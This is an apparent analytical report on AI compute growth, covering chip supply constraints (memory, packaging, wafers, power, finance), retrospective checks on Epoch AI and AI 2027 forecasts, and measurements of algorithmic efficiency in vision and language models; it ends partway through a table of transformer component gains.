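Bandwidth rises 3.2-fold from the B200 to the R300 Ultra, but bandwidth per dollar rises only 1.3-fold. Memory capacity per dollar roughly doubles. Dean made these estimates before the memory shortage described below, so the newer chips may offer less per dollar than the table shows.

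He also expected the standard Rubin chip to reach 6,000 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, with most of the gain over the B200 coming from a finer manufacturing process. Rubin reaches 4,000 trillion. Its 8-bit speed is 17,500 trillion, well above the 12,000 trillion that doubling his 16-bit forecast would give.

Power limits can't keep rising as they have either. Dean expected a Rubin chip to need about 3,300 watts of data-centre capacity, compared with 1,700 for a B200 and 1,000 for an H100. More efficient circuits would ease this problem. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculated the minimum energy that chips built with today's type of transistor use in switching, moving signals along wires and leakage, and concluded that efficiency could rise another 50- to 1,000-fold.

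One central estimate of the physical limit on chip energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, roughly 440 times what a GB300 achieves (about 1.1 × 10¹³). Even if efficiency grew by 40% a year, reaching that limit would take 18 years. Designers may not be able to keep up that pace, even though it is physically possible.

### Gains outside the processor

If growth in peak speed slows, growth in useful work may slow less. Faster memory and racks that link 72 GPUs explain much of the GB300's large advantage over the H100 on agent workloads, and designers can continue to improve both.

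Specialised chips offer larger gains, but they have drawbacks. Cerebras makes a chip, the WSE-3, from an entire silicon wafer and puts the memory on the same silicon. By Dean's figures, this memory moves 21,000 trillion bytes a second and the chip costs $2 million to $3 million, which gives about 50 times as much bandwidth per dollar as a B200. But the WSE-3 has only 44 GB of memory, about 1/200 as much per dollar as a B200. A large model needs many of these chips, which suit users who will pay for very fast answers.

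Gains from better memory and links are also limited. Once chips rarely wait for data, only more arithmetic capacity can raise their output, and growth falls back towards the trend in peak speed.

### Packaging, memory and logic

AI chips depend on scarce supplies of logic dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging. The logic dies do the arithmetic. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of them and prints dozens on each 12-inch silicon wafer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply the HBM. TSMC then mounts the logic and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, using a packaging process it calls CoWoS, because ordinary packaging can't provide enough connections between them.

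Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of AI chip components Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2025. It multiplied their chip sales by the materials each chip needs and adjusted for unsold inventory at Nvidia and AMD. The four companies used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and of HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers (those made with 3 to 5 nanometre processes).

Epoch AI inferred from these shares that packaging and memory were the main limits on production. The shares alone don't prove this, because hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so those designers would have a large share even if both were plentiful. Logic is different because phone and computer makers use the same wafers, and AI chip designers can outbid them.

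Better evidence of shortages comes from how the market changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded, and their share fell to 80–85%. According to Epoch AI, these are analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity:

| End of | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth from midpoint to midpoint |
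|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9 times |
| 2026 (expected) | 90,000–110,000 | 1.4 times |

As packaging became easier to get, memory became the bottleneck. Newer chips need far more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), compared with 141 GB for the H200. The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and about $20 billion of the increase went to HBM. US export controls cut off Chinese buyers, which raised the American designers' share but should have eased the shortage by removing a large source of demand.

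High-bandwidth memory (HBM) was still in short supply in May 2026. All three makers had effectively sold out by then, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

HBM supply could limit growth in computing power. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, while a B300 has about 115 GB for each H100-equivalent of 8-bit speed, so the HBM needed per unit of computing power rose about 13% a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024) cites one analyst firm's forecast of 45% annual growth in HBM production and SK Hynix's forecast of 60% growth in demand. If HBM supply grew at those rates and the ratio of memory to speed kept rising 13% a year, computing power sold could grow by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4 a year.

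Memory makers have so far done better than that. The HBM market grew from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, although part of this may reflect higher prices. Some of the earlier growth came from switching factories from ordinary memory to HBM. That can't continue forever, and it leaves less memory for phones and cars. Chip designers could also add arithmetic capacity without adding memory, but memory already limits performance on many tasks.

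### When AI could run out of advanced logic

Logic may be the next shortage. Suppose AI's use of advanced wafers grows 1.6 times a year, the rate at which TSMC planned in 2024 to expand its packaging. If total wafer output stays flat, a 12% share reaches 100% after t years, where

0.12 × 1.6ᵗ = 1, so t = ln(1/0.12) / ln 1.6 ≈ 4.5 years

Starting from 2025, that would be 2030. Total output isn't flat, however. If it grows by a factor of h a year, the AI share grows by only 1.6/h, and the formula becomes

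t = ln(1/0.12) / ln(1.6/h)

Several growth rates are plausible. TSMC's wafer capacity grew 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. Dean assumed 15% for advanced processes. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that TSMC's total capacity could grow 27% a year if it raised investment by 50% a year. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, which it derived from TSMC's revenue, put world output of advanced wafers at 2.5 million in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of about half. The table gives the number of years until AI would use everything:

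| Yearly growth in total output | AI use grows 1.6 times a year | AI use doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 8% | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| 27% | 9.2 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 33 | 7.4 |

The second column of results matters because Nvidia's die sales doubled in 2025. If they kept doubling each year, the limit would still come around 2030 even with 27% growth in output.

The 50% row is probably too optimistic. Dean mentions reports that some of TSMC's advanced lines had run at only 70% of capacity, so part of the increase in 2025 may have come from using idle capacity, which TSMC can do only once. Epoch AI also assumed constant wafer prices, so it would have counted any price rise as extra wafers.

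Shortages would start well before AI took 100% of the wafers, because phone makers won't give up all of theirs cheaply. Nvidia's move to a 3-nanometre process for Rubin brings shortages closer. If all of AI's 2025 logic demand had been for 3-nanometre wafers, it would have taken nearly 30% of that year's output. However, a single buyer can dominate a process, as Apple did in 2023 when it took about 90% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output, and AI chip designers can afford to pay more than most other customers.

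Dean expected limited wafer supply to slow growth in chip production after 2027 from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25 times. He also assumed that chips of a fixed size would get 1.35 times as fast each year, so the total computing power sold would still grow about 1.7 times a year.

### Electricity and construction

Developers also need sites with enough power to run the chips. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that US transmission lines typically took about 10 years to complete and that new power plants waited an average of five years for a grid connection. Large transformers could take two years to arrive. A developer who depends on new transmission lines therefore can't expand as quickly as chip designers release new products.

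Developers can avoid some of these delays by generating their own power, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build. They can also afford it. Epoch AI calculated that building and running gas plants for a fleet of H100s would add about 20% to the cost of the chips. It expected this to reach 40% by 2030 because it assumed chip performance would improve faster per dollar than per watt. The two have since improved at about the same rate, so the figure should stay closer to 20%. Permits, pipelines and equipment are therefore bigger obstacles to expanding the power supply than money.

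Construction has kept up so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. OpenAI's total data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data-centre capacity late. Such delays postpone the use of chips, so computing power in operation can temporarily grow more slowly than chip sales.

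### Finance

The current growth in spending is harder to sustain than the growth in electricity. Epoch AI found that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment, grew 23% a year. At those rates, Epoch AI expected investment to overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

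It did. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, reports how much cash four of the companies had left after investment in that quarter. The table compares this with the date when Epoch AI's trends would have taken each company below zero:

| Company | Cash left after investment, third quarter of 2026 | Date on trend |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | mid-2026 |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | early 2027 |
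| Meta | −$2.1 billion | third quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | third quarter of 2028 |

Together, the four spent about $26 billion more than they took in. Alphabet and Meta had shortfalls earlier than expected, although a $5.2 billion European Union fine accounted for more than half of Alphabet's. One quarter can be misleading, but Amazon also had a shortfall of $42 billion over the previous 12 months.

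FactSet (2026) reports that the companies were increasingly borrowing, selling shares and leasing equipment. They also remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its life. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic mostly rents its chips, so Amazon, Google and other suppliers bear much of the initial cost. Its revenue also grew from a yearly rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

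The Information argues instead that capital has become the main bottleneck, citing Jensen Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. But the hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, which suggests that customers had money and couldn't find enough chips. The evidence favours Epoch AI's view, at least for 2026.

The case for a financial limit later in the decade is much stronger. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest $720–740 billion in 2026, mostly for AI. At 70% growth a year, their investment would reach about $1.2 trillion in 2027 and $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI puts $1 trillion at about 3% of US economic output, so $6 trillion would be about 18% of today's output. Investment on that scale is plausible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

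If investment grew only as fast as operating cash flow, at 23% a year, the amount of computing power sold would still grow by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 a year, down from 2.5. This is because a dollar buys 30% to 49% more computing power each year, depending on the estimate.

The leading developers could delay the effect by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two developers that start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and have around 80% within five. After that, their computing power could grow no faster than the world's supply, which would also affect research on better methods.

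### What the slowdown since 2023 means

The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. There are three possible explanations for the slowdown.

The end of a temporary surge explains the fall in the rate from 6 to 2.5 very well. The rush for H100s and the switch to them from the A100 both came in 2023, and neither could happen again at the same scale in 2024. The rate since then is also close to the long-run rate of 2.3 for Nvidia's installed stock, as one would expect after a temporary jump.

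**A lull between chip generations** could explain the hints of a further slowdown in 2026. If so, growth should pick up once Rubin ships in large numbers. A test of this should use both 16-bit and 8-bit speed, because Rubin counts for more than twice as many H100-equivalents at 8 bits as at 16.

A lasting slowdown is possible because packaging capacity is growing more slowly each year, memory makers have sold all their supply, and the largest buyers now spend more than they earn. But demand showed no sign of weakening by late 2026. Fitzgerald found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta invested 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, above the 70% trend.

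The surge therefore best explains what has already happened. A lasting slowdown is likely later in the decade, because neither spending nor AI's share of wafers can keep rising at recent rates, but the sales data doesn't show one yet.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In August 2024, Epoch AI asked whether the compute used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. It expected electricity to be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing. Its more specific expectations are easier to check:

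| Quantity | Expected in August 2024 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2024 | 33,000–35,000 | 35,000–40,000 |
| Growth in CoWoS capacity, 2025 | 60% | about 87% |
| Yearly growth in GPU dies made | 30% to 100% | about 100% for Nvidia's sales in 2025 |
| AI data-centre power in North America, end of 2025 | about 6.5 gigawatts | roughly 10–13 gigawatts |
| Largest single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 | about 1.1 gigawatts by early 2026 |

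For the power row, Epoch AI started from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and expected growth of about 47% a year, which gives 6.5 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The estimate of the outcome assumes that each of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 needs 1.1 kilowatts. That figure is OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts divided by the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates it had. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the US share of computing power at 72%, which gives 10 to 13 gigawatts for the US.

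Epoch AI was right about packaging and memory but too cautious about how fast companies would expand. By 2025, companies had obtained about twice as much power as it had expected, and chip components limited them more than electricity did. Its ranking of constraints could still be correct by 2030, when the largest sites would need several times as much power.

Training compute is also on course. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run's compute quadruples each year from there, it will reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029.

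Epoch AI also estimated that by 2030 one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run (range 20 million to 400 million). If that developer had a quarter of the world's stock and used 80% of its share for training, the world stock would have to be 500 million. To reach that from 20 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to grow by a factor of 1.9 a year. It has grown faster than that in every recent year, so the estimate looks reasonable even if growth slows considerably. In *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI again judged that scaling would probably continue until 2030.

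### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean published his forecast in April 2025, so there has been less time to test it. He expected the world's stock of AI computing power to grow by a factor of about 2.25 a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

| Quantity | Dean | Later estimate or outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100-equivalents | about 7 million |
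| Computing power produced in 2025 | 11 million | about 13 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Growth of the stock in 2025 | 2.1 times | about 3 times |
| Data-centre power per H100-equivalent, 2025 | 750 watts | about 1,100 watts at OpenAI |

Dean's total for 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because two errors offset each other. He started from a larger stock than Epoch AI now estimates, then expected slower growth than occurred. He also underestimated chip production, expecting the total area of AI chips to grow 1.6-fold in 2025, while the number of dies that Nvidia sold doubled. He expected speed per unit of area to grow 1.36-fold, close to Nvidia's 1.4-fold gain per die.

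He forecast a total of 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, companies would buy about 32 million that year, bringing the total to 52 million, well above his forecast. Reaching 100 million a year later would then require sales of 48 million in 2027, only 1.5 times those of 2026, so his 2027 forecast could still hold if sales growth slowed considerably that year.

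## Compute needed to train a model to a fixed result

Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency by cutting the compute needed for a fixed result. Researchers can also describe the improvement by what it adds at a fixed budget. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain of a technique in four steps:

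1. Train a model with the old method and compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Measure the performance of a model that uses the new method and the same compute C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second model.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

This measure was designed for techniques that developers add after the main training run, but it works for any change of method. In the following invented example, loss is a model's error in predicting text (lower is better), and each fivefold increase in compute cuts it by about 8%.

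| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, old method | Loss, new method |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁰ | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 2.77 |
| 5 × 10²¹ | 2.77 | 2.55 |

With 10²¹ FLOP, the new method reaches a loss of 2.77. The old method needs 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach the same loss, so the compute-equivalent gain is 5. The new method also matches the old method's loss of 3.00 with a fifth of the compute, so algorithmic efficiency rises fivefold too. The two measures agree only because the example assumes the same gain at every compute budget, and they can differ when the gain depends on scale. Forecasters often multiply the gain by the compute a developer used and call the result effective compute. For a model trained with the new method using 10²¹ FLOP, effective compute is 5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

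### What to hold fixed

A compute-equivalent gain applies to one task and one level of performance, so measured efficiency can depend on the benchmark, a problem that *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) raises. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's InstructGPT method, which trains a finished model further on human examples and preferences, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions. They estimate a gain of more than 130 on some other language benchmarks and no gain on many others.

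(Most of these estimates are lower bounds. Toolformer, a small model that can use a calculator and other tools, beat GPT-3 on maths tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain is therefore above 20, but the comparison can't show how far above.)

A study that keeps the training data fixed measures only how well each method uses that data. If developers can choose their own data, the measured gain also includes the benefit of cleaner or more relevant text. Software in the broad sense covers a model's architecture (how its parts are arranged), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts its parameters), the balance between model size and amount of data, and data quality. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), researcher Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" to "algorithmic progress" because most of the gain may come from better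 data.

Shorter number formats and higher utilisation don't count as reductions in compute, because they let a chip complete the same operations sooner. The usual measures also cover only the final training run, not the experiments that led to it.

### Early measurements on images

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured the compute that later models needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their version of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained each later model on the same data until it reached that score. To calculate compute, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of training images and the number of passes through the data (epochs).

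| Model | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in FLOP per epoch | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed more operations per epoch than AlexNet but far fewer epochs to reach the same accuracy. By 2019, the compute needed to reach that accuracy had fallen 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown reported this as a halving every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 2^(12/16), or 1.68, a year.

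Small training choices affected the measured efficiency gain. Changing how quickly the step size shrank during training often raised a model's measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Over seven years, that lowers the average yearly efficiency gain only from a factor of 1.72 to 1.63.

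The choice of task mattered more. In machine translation, a 2017 model matched a 2014 model with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. Hernandez and Brown also thought 44 times was probably too low even for images. Their method counts savings only from the first model to reach the target, so it misses whatever AlexNet saved compared with earlier methods.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to using a single target score. An old method may need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach a difficult score, which makes newer methods look far better. They calculated that the choice of score could change the estimated pace of progress about tenfold. Hernandez and Brown had checked one harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of the ResNet-50 model, and found a halving time of 17 months. This supports their estimate for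 scores in this range but not for much harder ones.

Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted an equation to the published accuracy of many ImageNet models. In simplified form, its compute term is:

effective compute (in logarithms) = constant + 0.159 × years since 2012 + 0.154 × ln(compute)

One year of better methods adds 0.159. A developer could get the same increase by raising ln(compute) by 0.159/0.154, or 1.03, which means using 2.8 times as much compute. The published estimate is close to this. It finds that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every nine months, so a year of better methods is equivalent to using 2.5 times as much compute. The 95% interval for the halving time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a factor of 8 to 1.4 a year.

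They avoided retrained versions of old models, because newer programming libraries might have improved them. They also excluded models designed partly by computer search. That rule would remove EfficientNet, the last point in Hernandez and Brown's series, so the two studies differ in their samples as well as their methods.

### The language-model equation

Ho and colleagues took the same approach to language models. They collected results for about 400 models from more than 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves. The tests used text from Wikipedia (WikiText-103 and WikiText-2) and an older collection called Penn Treebank. About 231 models had all the necessary information, and keeping at most three per paper removed about 50 more.

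Their measure was perplexity, which equals e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose between 20 equally likely tokens. They started from a scaling law in a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues, usually known as the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The second term is the extra loss from having a limited model, and the third is the extra loss from having limited data. A, B, α and β are constants that the analyst estimates. Ho and colleagues then let both terms shrink over time:

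L = E + (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the model's publication date in years and Y₀ is a reference date. The constants a and b set how quickly better methods reduce the two kinds of extra loss. (The paper calls them α_year and β_year.)

One year of progress multiplies the model-size term by e^(−a). Making the model e^(a/α) times as large would have the same effect, because the term contains N^α. In the same way, a year of progress is worth e^(b/β) times as much data. Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute grows by the product of these two factors. The halving time in years is therefore:

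T = ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

The 2024 preprint's estimates were a = 0.004, α = 0.068, b = 0.036 and β = 0.040:

T = 0.693 / (0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040) = 0.693 / (0.06 + 0.90) ≈ 0.72 years

This is 8.7 months, or growth of 2.6 times a year. The published 8.4 months is the median of 100 bootstrap samples.

Nearly all of the progress in this calculation comes from the data term, as if developers had 2.5 times as much data each year but models only 6% larger. This split is unreliable because neither a nor b was statistically significant by itself. Raising one and lowering the other would have fit the data almost equally well. The sum in the formula was estimated much more precisely.

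Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. The preferred variant explained about 91% of the variation in the left-out results. It sets E to zero because the data weren't sufficient to estimate E precisely. Including E changed the halving time only slightly, to 8.8 months.

Ho and colleagues used versions of this approach to estimate the effect of two innovations: the transformer, the 2017 architecture behind most current language models, and the Chinchilla paper's advice to train smaller models on more text. The preprint estimated the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. It put Chinchilla's gain at 1.75 to 4, depending on the model's size, which Epoch AI equated to 8 to 16 months of progress. The later conference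 version raised the transformer's gain to 9.6 and cut Chinchilla's to between 1.25 and 1.6, or about two to five months. Estimates for individual innovations are evidently less stable than the estimate of the overall rate.

### How much came from scale

At one halving every 7.5 months, the compute needed to train a model to a fixed result fell 22,000-fold over the nine years from 2014 to 2023 (14.4 halvings). The compute used for training grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, better methods account for 42% of that growth and scale for 58%.

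Ho and colleagues were cautious about the estimated 22,000-fold gain, which is an extrapolation. They saw no gain of even 10,000-fold between any two models in their data. This doesn't refute the estimate, because early researchers rarely trained models with enough compute to make such a comparison possible.

They also calculated how much each factor had reduced the loss between particular pairs of models. The answer depends on the order in which one changes the model's size, data and methods, so they averaged over every order (a technique called Shapley values). The preprint gives these results, among others:

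| Comparison | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-2 (2019) | 95% | 5% |

(Recurrent networks read text one token at a time, and the LSTM is an improved type.)

Across all pairs, scale accounted for 60 to 95% of the improvement and better methods for 5 to 40%. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a more even split for images. Between AlexNet and the large vision model ViT-H/14, they attributed 44% of the improvement to methods, 44% to compute and 12% to data.

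A falling share for methods doesn't mean that invention slowed, because training compute rose sharply around 2018. When Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, at the start of a year between 2016 and 2020, the later rate was always at least slightly faster. The difference was large only for the 2017 break, and they had too little data to detect small changes. This weakly supports applying the 2012–2023 average to the years since 2019.

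### Why the interval changed

The preprint's abstract gives a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months for the halving time, which is a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year. The version published at NeurIPS gives a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, or a factor of 1.5 to 64 per year. The published interval is wider even though a lower confidence level should make it narrower. Most of this change comes from quoting a different estimate rather than from weaker evidence.

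The preprint's abstract used the preferred equation alone, while the NeurIPS abstract used estimates pooled from many equations. Both versions contain both kinds of estimate, so it is possible to compare them directly:

| Version and estimate | Halving time in months (95% interval) | Yearly factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 (4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) |
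| NeurIPS, preferred equation | 6.1 (2.4 to 14.8) | 3.9 (1.8 to 32) |
| Preprint, pooled | 7.8 (1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9 (1.6 to 256) |
| NeurIPS, pooled | 7.5 (0.9 to 24.6) | 3.0 (1.4 to about 10,000) |

The intervals widened for two reasons. Ho and colleagues rechecked their data and corrected errors, which moved the preferred estimate from 8.4 to 6.1 months. They also stopped pooling the ten best-performing pairs of an equation and a fitting setting, which could include the same equation several times, and instead pooled each equation once, with its best setting. This better represents the disagreement between equations.

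(The main text of the NeurIPS paper labels its pooled range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but the abstract and an appendix call it a 90% interval. The wider 95% range in the table suggests that 90% is correct.)

The wider interval better reflects the uncertainty, because nobody knows which equation is right. Its fast end, a 64-fold reduction in compute per year, isn't credible, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of it. At that rate, matching the result of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run two years later would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. The slow end, a 1.5-fold reduction per year, is more plausible and matters more for forecasts. At that rate, matching the same result would still take about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

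### Weak points of the study

About 80% of the study's models with known training compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, used about 50,000 times as much compute as the top of that range. Applying the threefold rate to today's leading models therefore assumes that methods improve equally fast at compute levels where the study had very little data.

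Perplexity on Wikipedia text is also a weak target because it doesn't directly measure whether a model can write software or solve maths problems, and developers can lower it by training on similar text. In one replication of a small GPT-3 model, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Ho and colleagues estimate that perplexity falls by about 10% in a typical year, so this change matched almost four years of progress.

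Researchers also split text into tokens in different ways and reported results differently. Switching from whole words to parts of words lowered one older network's perplexity by about 30%. Ho and colleagues tested several of these problems, using the corrected data for which the preferred equation gives 6.1 months:

| Change to the analysis | Median halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| Allow for the number of different tokens | 5.5 |
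| Use only models trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 |
| Count every pass through the training data | 3.0 |
| The same, assuming one pass where the number is unknown | 1.7 |

The first two changes make little difference, which suggests that differences in tokens and test-set leaks don't explain the result. The last two make a large difference. In the main analysis, D counts each piece of text once even if the model trained on it hundreds of times, so 6ND can greatly understate the compute used. Counting every pass overstates the contribution of repeated text, which improves a model less and less. With the last change, the interval includes zero progress.

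The study's data also makes it difficult to separate methods from scale, since both improved at the same time. The equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho accepts that this is false and calls a critique by the researcher Parker Whitfill "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill argued that the assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. (Whitfill also found an error in the study's code, but it hardly changed the results.)

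A simpler check, which doesn't use the equation, is to find later models that matched an earlier one with less compute. In the NeurIPS version, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 11.7 months, while the compute needed to match ALiBi, a later model, halved every 16.6 months. These rates equal efficiency gains of 2.0 and 1.7 times a year, well below 3. The preprint had found much faster gains using GPT-2 and Gopher, of 4.1 and 3.3 times a year. Each comparison includes so few models that the results are evidence of rapid progress but not of whether the rate is 2 or 4.

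The study uses data up to 2023 and covers only the main training run, so it misses reasoning models, which developers train further to work through a problem before answering. It also excludes models trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

### The missing figure on Epoch AI's dashboard

Later studies that measure capability instead of perplexity tend to find faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts models on a common capability scale. Anson Ho's essay lists its main estimate as a factor of 6 a year, with intervals from 2 to 50 across model families. A second method gave a factor of 20, and directly matching models gave about 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. Not every newer estimate is higher, however. In 2025, Whitfill and two co-authors estimated a factor of 3 a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

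Epoch AI's public dashboard no longer gives a growth rate for algorithmic improvement, which was one of the six topics Epoch AI listed at the dashboard's launch. The dashboard showed growth of 3 times a year until at least spring 2026. The version of 5 November 2026 still mentions software efficiency as a cause of progress, but its headline figures cover model capabilities, training compute, chip sales, chip performance per dollar and data centres.

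Epoch AI doesn't explain the change on the dashboard. It still tracks these gains, according to *AI software progress*, a page that collects its work on the subject, but the page doesn't include a yearly rate or a reason for removing the old one.

Anson Ho's February 2026 essay comes closest to explaining why the figure disappeared, although it was published before that happened and presents only his own views. He thought the evidence was too poor to state with confidence that progress is 3 times a year, or any other specific rate. His best guess was about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. That guess includes training after the main run, which the 2024 study left out, so it doesn't directly correct the older figure.

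## Is the threefold yearly gain steady invention, and can it last?

Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a fixed result fell about threefold a year. This does not necessarily mean that researchers make their methods three times as good every year, or that the gain will continue as long as the research does.

Even if the threefold figure is right, it does not show that invention is steady or that the gain can last. A single idea can produce a larger gain each year simply because developers apply it with more compute. In that case, the measured gain depends on growing compute budgets as well as new ideas, and it slows when budget growth slows.

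### How one idea can keep producing gains

Suppose that a model's loss falls towards a floor E as a power of the compute C. The old method has exponent a and the new one exponent b:

old method: L − E = A × C^(−a)

new method: L − E = B × C^(−b)

(These exponents are not the yearly rates a and b in Ho and colleagues' equation.) To match a model that used the new method and compute C, the old method needs compute C′, where

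A × C′^(−a) = B × C^(−b), so C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

The compute-equivalent gain is C′ divided by C:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every compute budget. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. With b/a = 1.2, a thousandfold rise in compute multiplies the gain by 1,000^0.2, or about 4, even without any new algorithmic ideas.

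Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate the thousandfold rise takes just over four years. Over that period, anyone comparing the latest models with the old method would see efficiency improve by 38% a year, even with no new inventions.

### What produced the 22,000-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated up to 2023. They took a tiny transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

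| Modern component | What it does | Gain over the older version |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | Transforms the signals inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Rotary encoding | Tells the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| RMSNorm before each layer | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.87 |
| Cosine schedule | Shrinks the step size during training | under 1.05 |
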